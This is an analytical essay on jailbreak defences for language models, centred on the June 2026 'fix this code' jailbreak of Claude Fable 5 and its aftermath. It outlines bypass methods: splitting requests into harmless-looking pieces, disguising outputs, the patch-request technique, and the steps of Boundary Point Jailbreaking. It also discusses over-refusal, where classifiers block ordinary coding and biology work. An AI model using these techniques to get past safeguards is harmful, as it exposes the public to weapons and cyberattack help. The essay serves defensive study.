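Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also causes more false positives. A better classifier can catch more harmful requests with fewer false positives, but for any given classifier the developer has to choose a threshold. Sharma and colleagues began by setting limits on false positives. In ordinary conversations with several turns, for example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the share of harmless requests refused. Within these limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks.

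A developer may also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these the safety margin. In the table, a harmful request that would normally score 0.6 gets past a threshold of 0.5 if an attacker disguises it enough to lower its score by 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the disguise has to lower the score by 0.4. A weak jailbreak may then unlock only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than it gave any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

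When harmful requests are rare, catching a few more of them can mean many more false positives. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If a classifier catches 99 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the rest, it blocks 990 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

If a lower threshold catches 99.9 percent of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones, it stops 9 more harmful requests and about 50,000 more harmless ones. That is over 5,500 extra refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. A developer might accept this tradeoff to block help with a biological weapon, but probably wouldn't to block an insulting poem.

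### Testing the first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training usually cannot tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use. If a jailbreak gets a detailed answer 60 percent of the time, and a process has ten steps that each need such an answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they call illustrative. It assumes the steps are independent and would underestimate the success rate of an attacker who can retry and recognise a good answer.

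Anthropic invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks, recruiting them through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part. They received a description of the system and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got detailed answers. A language model graded each answer by how many key facts it shared with answers from a model without safeguards.

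The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail of the unguarded model, though nine reached that level on more than six questions. Many of the best results came from softening the questions or producing very long answers that happened to contain enough key facts, so Sharma and colleagues think these answers were less useful than one would expect from their scores.

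However, this prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version with smaller classifiers, new thresholds and more rules about harmless content. It covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with automated attacks, including some types missing from the classifiers' training data. The classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased computation by 23.7 percent and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

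The evidence of strong protection and the evidence of few refusals therefore come from different systems. Skilled people attacked the version that refused 44 percent of traffic, while the practical version faced a fixed set of attacks, a kind of test that has made many other defences look better than they were. Broader coverage also led to more refusals. A version that used the improved methods and a different set of rules to cover all four types of weapon wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

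According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, participants in a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak in the first generation. The original paper reports none, so the discovery probably came later, perhaps during the public demonstration of 3 to 10 February 2025 (The Decoder, 2025).

### A cheaper successor

Further testing showed that the first generation of classifiers was vulnerable because it examined requests and answers separately. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. These methods also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered its score on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other.

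*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded. The company replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with the request. This made disguises harder for attackers to find but took 50 percent more computation. Anthropic then added a first classifier that uses less computation, screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to the exchange classifier. The first classifier can be overcautious because the cases it flags are checked again instead of refused.

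In the final version, the first screen is a probe, a simple formula applied to internal signals the main model already computes as it writes. For one publicly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Of 10 million requests, about 550,000 would go to the second classifier and about 5,000 would be refused.

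The table compares the versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computation, last generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
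| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1 percent to the computation of the model it protects, down from 23.7 percent for the first generation.

The change in the refusal rate depends on which earlier system the final one is compared with. Anthropic reports a drop of 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of traffic. But the last-generation system in the table refused 0.073 percent, and compared with that system the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

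The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no harder to break than the previous generation, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have had about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none, assuming the attempts were independent. The comparison is also less reliable because the systems protected different models and Anthropic changed the test questions and payments over time.

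No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. None found one for the two-stage system within the bounty programme either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Even with these doubts, safety classifiers reduce normal performance far less than adversarial training, which often lowers an image classifier's accuracy by several points across all images. One reason is that safety classifiers cover only a few dangerous subjects, so most users never ask anything that scores near the threshold.

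### Repairing a filter from one example

If some jailbreaks will always get through, repairing the filter quickly matters as much as making it strong. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block six known types of jailbreak after seeing just one successful example of each.

The researchers had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each type of attack, aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained an existing request filter on the imitations and on harmless requests, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same. Averaged over three language models, the success rate of new attacks of the same types fell by 99.6 percent. For variants that the filter had not seen, such as the same trick with a different encoding of the request, it fell by 93.6 percent. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

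Much of this improvement came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter on repeated copies of the original examples instead, about 12 percent of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3 percent with the imitations. They also tried filters that search for fixed text patterns, like the signatures in traditional antivirus software. These worked well against the same types of attack, but their performance dropped more on the variants.

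The test shows that a filter can learn to block more than the exact attack it was shown. It doesn't show that the repair will last, because Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance and no attacker studied the updated filter to look for a way past it, as the newly trained attackers did with KataGo.

Rapid response also requires someone to notice the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise harmful answers after users have received them. This may be soon enough if an attacker needs many answers over weeks, but it is too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

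### How much investment can achieve

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares four leading models under the same attacks. The team assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced attacker.

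The team used the attacks to try to get help with 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team first tried each attack on a small sample and continued only with the attacks that did well. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one area.

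| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would actually pay. The comparison shows that one company's filter does little to protect the public by itself, because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok.

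*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. It argues that other developers could catch up using publicly described methods. The attack results alone cannot prove this, because they show which models failed but not why. However, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI also withstood every attack, while Grok's developer made uneven progress. The expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer version did no better in the other four areas.

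In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports similar evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Davies credits engineering work for the increase, because a model's general ability had little to do with how well it resisted jailbreaks. But his team eventually broke every system it tested.

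Stronger protection may also mean more refusals, which FAR.AI's ranking does not account for. A model that refused every question about chemistry would rank very high. Some of Fable 5's resistance may come from its large safety margin, so a developer that wanted to match it might have to refuse more harmless requests.

The zeros in the table also don't rule out a universal jailbreak. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate is very probably below about 0.3 percent, but 0.3 percent of 100 million combinations is still 300,000. The automated grader may also have overlooked some working jailbreaks, because it missed 23.6 percent of the successful answers in a sample that people checked. If it missed the same share throughout, a method that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent, below the threshold.

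Most importantly, Timm and colleagues used only attacks fixed in advance. They left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses because these cost much more to run, although they note that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The test also didn't cover jailbreaks that work on only a few requests, like the one researchers at Amazon had already found for Fable 5 in June.

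## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later. Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards, and the US government had responded by restricting who could use the model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, and users got the model back on 1 July. The classifier blocks the researchers' technique, but it also interferes with ordinary programming work more often than before.

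Most of the dates below come from Anthropic. The date of the call to officials comes from *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells US officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends the model for all users |
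| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5, a less restricted version, again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| 7 August | Anthropic loosens Fable 5's biology classifier |

### The safeguards at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so it gave that version only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, has added classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

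In a bug-bounty programme before the launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's safety document for the model as saying that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

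Anthropic therefore expected some jailbreaks and aimed to make them either narrow or very hard to find. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks. It says this change carried "real costs" with customers.

### What Amazon found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request and describes it in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps.

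According to Anthropic, in one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concerns centred on such demonstrations. Security teams also use these demonstrations to understand a vulnerability and check that a patch works.

A request to fix code can reveal a vulnerability because the patch shows where it was. If the model fixes a buffer overflow by adding a length check on line 40, anyone who compares the two versions learns that overlong input will break the original there. The owner can use the patch to protect the program, and an attacker can use what it reveals against everyone who still runs the old version. Both make the same request, so a classifier given only the request and the code has little basis for telling them apart.

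### What happened before the shutdown

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon "promptly" notified Anthropic, but they give no date. On 15 June, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. Amazon tested the model after its release on 9 June, and Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report by the evening of 12 June, so Anthropic probably had the report for at most three days before the government acted.

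Accounts also differ on how the government found out. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June, during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to the same day. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning.

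The government's side says it gave Anthropic a chance to act. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws partly on Politico, reports that officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

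Before the order, Anthropic did not change the safeguards or withdraw the model. It checked whether other models could find the same vulnerabilities and apparently also asked Moussouris for her opinion. Ninety minutes is too short to train and test a new classifier, so by that afternoon the practical question was whether Anthropic would withdraw the model.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, wherever they lived. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

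### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic mainly argued that weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore held that the jailbreak unlocked only requests that were probably harmless and fell inside the safety margin. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

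About 100 security professionals agreed and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Kahn. They wrote that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that removing such models would hurt defenders.

Government officials were more worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argues that it is hard not to call a bypass serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. He also accuses Anthropic of inconsistency because it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Another official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

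Other concerns may have contributed to the decision. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the same jailbreak, though Financial Express notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said officials never raised the suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

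Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, but it is weaker evidence about the technique because the researchers used known and planted vulnerabilities that less capable models could also find. The comparison therefore could not show whether "fix this code" would make Fable 5 reveal flaws that only a more capable model can find. A test on code with such flaws would have addressed the government's concern more directly.

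Mythos is notable mainly because it can find several vulnerabilities and combine them into a complete attack without help. Kahn points out that the jailbreak, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock this ability. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as narrow, though the government may have had evidence it did not publish. On 26 June, CNAS called the jailbreak's severity "contested" and recommended that the government set up a standing process for testing reported jailbreaks.

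### The new classifier

During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many experts told Herrera and Nolan that no one knows how to build them. The eventual fix was much more limited. Like other filters, it was a mitigation: Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give some information, but Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

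Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but it doesn't describe their tests or give any results. Since CAISI's verdict covers both sets, it gives little indication of how much the new classifier improved them. If anything, it supports Anthropic's claim that the model was already well protected.

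Amazon's security testers also worked on the new safeguards. Amy Herzog, head of security at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, writes in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the safeguards further reduce the risk of misuse. Amazon is well placed to judge whether the jailbreak it found still works, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to the model.

The fallback limits what the fix can achieve. When the classifier blocks a request to fix code, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. An attacker who repeated Amazon's experiment might therefore get much the same answers from the older model. The classifier helps only when code has flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot. Those flaws matter most for security, but the published comparison did not cover them.

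### What 99 percent on one technique shows

Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tested or how much they differed from Amazon's prompts. If every test used the prompt "fix this code", the results reveal little about other requests that could also lead the model to expose a vulnerability, such as preparing the code for a security audit or rewriting it in another language without carrying over any mistakes. The 99 percent figure would mean more if the tests included many such variations.

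In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, unseen variants got past the retrained filters about 16 times as often as jailbreaks of the known types, relative to each group's original success rate. This gives a rough idea of how much variation can matter.

CNAS describes a method that automates the search for a variation that works. Normally, an attacker who gets a refusal doesn't learn how close the attempt came to succeeding. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026, gets around this problem:

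1. The attacker takes a batch of harmful prompts that the system blocks, and distorts their wording at random until some get through.
2. The share that gets through serves as a score. The attacker tries out extra text to add to the prompts and keeps whatever raises the score.
3. The attacker gradually reduces the distortion while improving the added text.
4. In the end, the prompts are readable again, and the added text gets them past the safeguards. It often works on other prompts too.

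The attacker needs only the system's responses, so the method can adapt to a new classifier without knowledge of how the classifier works. CNAS says the method began a period in which jailbreaks were easier to discover. In April 2026, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

A new classifier can force an attacker to search for a new jailbreak, but nobody can tell from a block rate for Amazon's technique how long that search would take. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. When it announced Fable 5's return, it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model, and it invited outside researchers to submit new cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne.

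### What users lost

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The rate can be much higher for some users. Suppose the safeguards trigger in 4 of every 100 sessions, and all 4 are among the 8 sessions about security or biology. Half of the sessions on those subjects are then affected.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is less precise. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, documentation for developers using the model through Amazon's cloud, warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than for earlier Claude models. It also says that developers' software must handle these refusals. If a block comes partway through an answer, the customer still pays for the text written so far. In their open letter, security professionals said the safeguards were so aggressive that people in the field joked about them on launch day.

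Anthropic had expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline after the launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Three weeks later, the new classifier increased these fallbacks for coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say by how much, and the launch figure predates the change.

Moussouris had predicted this before Anthropic announced the new classifier, writing that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. She complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine defensive work now goes to a weaker model and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Her first claim was too strong if she meant that no filter could block the reported technique, but she was right that blocking it would also obstruct defenders, because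 they make the same requests.

The suspension affected far more people than the classifier did. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Subscribers who expected to use it at no extra cost until 22 June had it for less than four days. Other Claude models remained available, so most users could switch to an older one. The 19 days include negotiations with the government, and Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready, so they don't show how long the repair took.

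Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, permits searches for vulnerabilities in source code and triggers its classifiers far less often than Fable 5, according to the security company MindFort. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it scored 70 percent on a coding benchmark, against 70.5 percent for Fable 5, at less than half the cost per task. A programmer whose harmless request Fable 5 blocks may therefore lose little by switching to Opus 5. The availability of Opus 5 also weakens the case for blocking the request, unless Fable 5 is much better at finding vulnerabilities, which a general coding benchmark doesn't measure.

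### The August update to the biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On 7 August, about two months after the launch, the company introduced a less restrictive version. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's own testing.

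Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 can now answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. It still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which was Opus 4.8 until Opus 5 replaced it on release.

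The 85 percent figure measures how many fewer requests the classifier blocks, but not which ones it still blocks. Suppose it used to block 1,000 requests, 990 harmless and 10 harmful. After an 85 percent reduction, it blocks 150. These might include all 10 harmful requests or only 5. If they include only 5, half the harmful requests it used to block now get through, but the reduction is still 85 percent.

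Telling these cases apart would require knowing the share of harmful requests that the classifier missed before and after the update. In its announcement, Anthropic says only that it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research questions. It doesn't give the share of harmless biology requests that the classifier still blocks, or say whether the update made jailbreaks easier.

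False positives could plausibly still fall a lot without a similar loss of security, because the original classifier was barely designed to separate harmless biology from the rest. A question about a blood test has little in common with one about modifying a virus, so more detailed rules can distinguish them. Professional research is much harder to classify, because a scientist developing a vaccine may need to grow the same pathogen as someone developing a weapon, just as a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to fix the same code. Anthropic plans to offer these researchers separate access through programmes for trusted users.

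## What partial fixes mean for repair deadlines and disclosure

Anthropic had the report of the Fable 5 jailbreak for at most three days before the US government acted. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually gives the vendor much longer. The finder reports the flaw privately and keeps the details secret for a fixed period, so the vendor can write a patch and users can install it before attackers learn how the flaw works. The deadline also pressures the vendor, because the finder may publish once it passes, even if there is no patch. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, suits flaws that have a definite fix. It is harder to apply to a model, because the vendor may have only a filter to offer and nobody can be sure the flaw is gone.

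### The usual timetable

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, has one of the best-known timetables. Its *90+30 policy* gave a vendor 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it. If the patch came out on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, it published then, unless the vendor could finish within another 14 days. Project Zero (2019) lists only 10 extensions in 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown.

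In November 2026, Project Zero replaced this timetable, which Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) called "clearly insufficient". Language models help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. Attackers can also use them to work out almost at once what a patch repairs, so keeping the details secret for another 30 days protects few users. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Project Zero now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if the vendor has no fix. The period drops to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

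For flaws Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details.

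The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, either open-source programs or closed-source ones it has permission to examine. It does not generally cover outsiders' reports to Anthropic, which fall under a separate policy, so Anthropic has not promised to fix a jailbreak of Claude within 30 days.

Shorter deadlines are controversial even for ordinary bugs. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that a strict deadline could make them neglect more severe bugs reported by others. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent. Some of the reports may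 have been recent, but the figure suggests that finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them.

Not every company sets a deadline. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says that OpenAI usually publishes a flaw in someone else's software only with the vendor's consent. Other efforts are meant to speed up repairs. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites in June to give critical open-source projects a shared security response team.

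### Where the timetable breaks down

A deadline only makes sense if the vendor can produce a fix. No one knows how to remove prompt injection from a language model, so 90 days of work will produce a mitigation at best. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic about jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. That is plausible for the reported technique, which a developer can train a classifier to block, but less plausible for all the variations on it.

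Someone also has to decide when the fix is finished. Reading code can't show whether a retrained classifier is fixed, so people have to test it with more attacks. Project Zero found that negotiating with vendors over whether a bug was fixed was becoming unmanageable even for ordinary software, and its new policy avoids most of these negotiations by setting the publication date in advance. The same rule would help a model's developer and the finder avoid an argument they might never settle. But the finder would also be publishing a working attack while variants of it still succeeded.

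A shared minimum test might make "fixed" easier to define. FAR.AI has published one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out attacks that a leading model should withstand. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) says that passing does not make a model secure. A vendor could meet such a standard by a deadline, whereas it could not meet a requirement to stop every jailbreak.

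Ordinary patches have few downsides, so a security team can install the important ones without much thought. Fixes for models often have larger downsides, and Lohn and Hoffman conclude that ignoring an available patch may sometimes be the best security decision. An operator who rarely faces attacks could reasonably keep the old model, even after the details of its flaw become public.

The timetable also assumes that users run the same few versions of a program. Even in ordinary software, fixes can spread slowly. Willis (2025) describes an "upstream patch gap", in which one company has a fix but the companies that build its code into their own products have not yet passed it on. Models that users have downloaded and fine-tuned have a similar gap, and the developer cannot update those copies. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) add in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that some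 organisations continually retrain their models on new data, so an attack and its mitigation may not carry over to the next version.

The finder and the vendor may not even agree that there is a flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses confuse a face-recognition system. The wearer may be attacking the system or just blocking the sun.

### Repair in stages

There may never be a single patch, so a developer can use several measures that take different amounts of time. The table gives one example of each from the cases above. The times depend heavily on the product, so their order is only rough.

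| Measure | Example and time taken | What it leaves open or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw or restrict the feature | Fable 5: offline within hours of the government's order | Legitimate users lose the feature |
| Add a filter | Fable 5's new classifier: under three weeks | Variants may get through, and more harmless requests fail |
| Retune the filter | Fable 5's biology classifier: about two months after launch | Some harmful requests may get through again |
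| Retrain the model | KataGo: about five months until the original attack stopped working | New variants still succeed |
| Change the surrounding system | Microsoft 365 Copilot after EchoLeak: about four months | The model can still be fooled, and some functions disappear |

Withdrawal is the fastest of these measures and the only one that stops every attack on a hosted model. It can be limited to part of a product. For example, the operator of an email agent can remove its permission to send messages but still let it summarise them. Once a filter is ready, the operator can restore the permission and continue with the slower repairs.

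Developers can retune safeguards differently for different groups of users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, each with its own checks on who may join. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the first level, meant for people who defend their own systems, they blocked 46 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded. At the second level, for authorised attack testing, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

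Verified access lets a developer keep a strict filter for the public without blocking every professional. But these tests used offensive tasks, so they don't show how much everyday defensive work the filter still interrupts. Individual researchers also cannot currently get the second level of access, even though independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies have to fix.

### A slow patch or a fast filter

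These numbers are invented to illustrate the choice. Suppose attackers try to exploit a flaw 1,000 times a day, and every attempt succeeds until the developer releases a fix. The developer can release a complete patch after 30 days, or a filter after 5 days that still lets 1 percent of attempts succeed. The table shows the total number of successful attacks so far.

| After | Complete patch on day 30 | Filter on day 5 | Filter on day 5, patch on day 30 |
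|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 5,250 | 5,250 |
| 1 year | 30,000 | 8,600 | 5,250 |
| 2,505 days | 30,000 | 30,000 | 5,250 |

By this measure, the partial fix does better for almost seven years. For a flaw that causes a small loss each time it is exploited, such as spam getting past a detector, the developer should clearly release the filter first.

The result changes if the attacker needs to succeed only once, as when he wants one confidential file. Suppose he makes 100 independent attempts a day. Before any fix, he succeeds every day. With the filter, he has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once each day. By day 45 with the filter, he has had as many successful days, on average, as he would have had in the first 30 days with the slow patch. If the file was already there on day 1, neither option protects it, and the operator would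 have had to withdraw the feature at once to do so.

The calculation also assumes that the filter stays as effective as it was on its first day. Suppose that on day 30 someone publishes a variant that gets through half the time. The filter then lets through 500 attacks a day, and the total passes 30,000 on day 80 instead of after almost seven years. A developer can avoid this by noticing the variant and retraining the filter, so the advantage of a fast filter depends on continued monitoring.

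If the service receives a million harmless requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of them, 5,000 fail each day the filter stays in place. A complete patch with no side effects would avoid that, which is a good reason to keep working on one. But for many model flaws no such patch is available, and the choice is between the filter and leaving the flaw open.

### Who should be told

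Lohn and Hoffman argue that if vendors can't fully secure their models, users will have to make more of the security decisions. For example, a phone's owner can decide whether to turn off face recognition and which data is too sensitive to keep on the phone. Disclosures should therefore inform users and their security teams as well as vendors, and describe mitigations even when no patch exists.

British government policy was not to disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or vulnerable by design, on the grounds that fixing one flaw would not make the software secure. Applied to machine learning, the same reasoning could leave users of many systems unaware of the risk. Secrecy is also harder to justify if users can reduce the risk without a patch, such as by adding a second sensor or removing an agent's access to private files.

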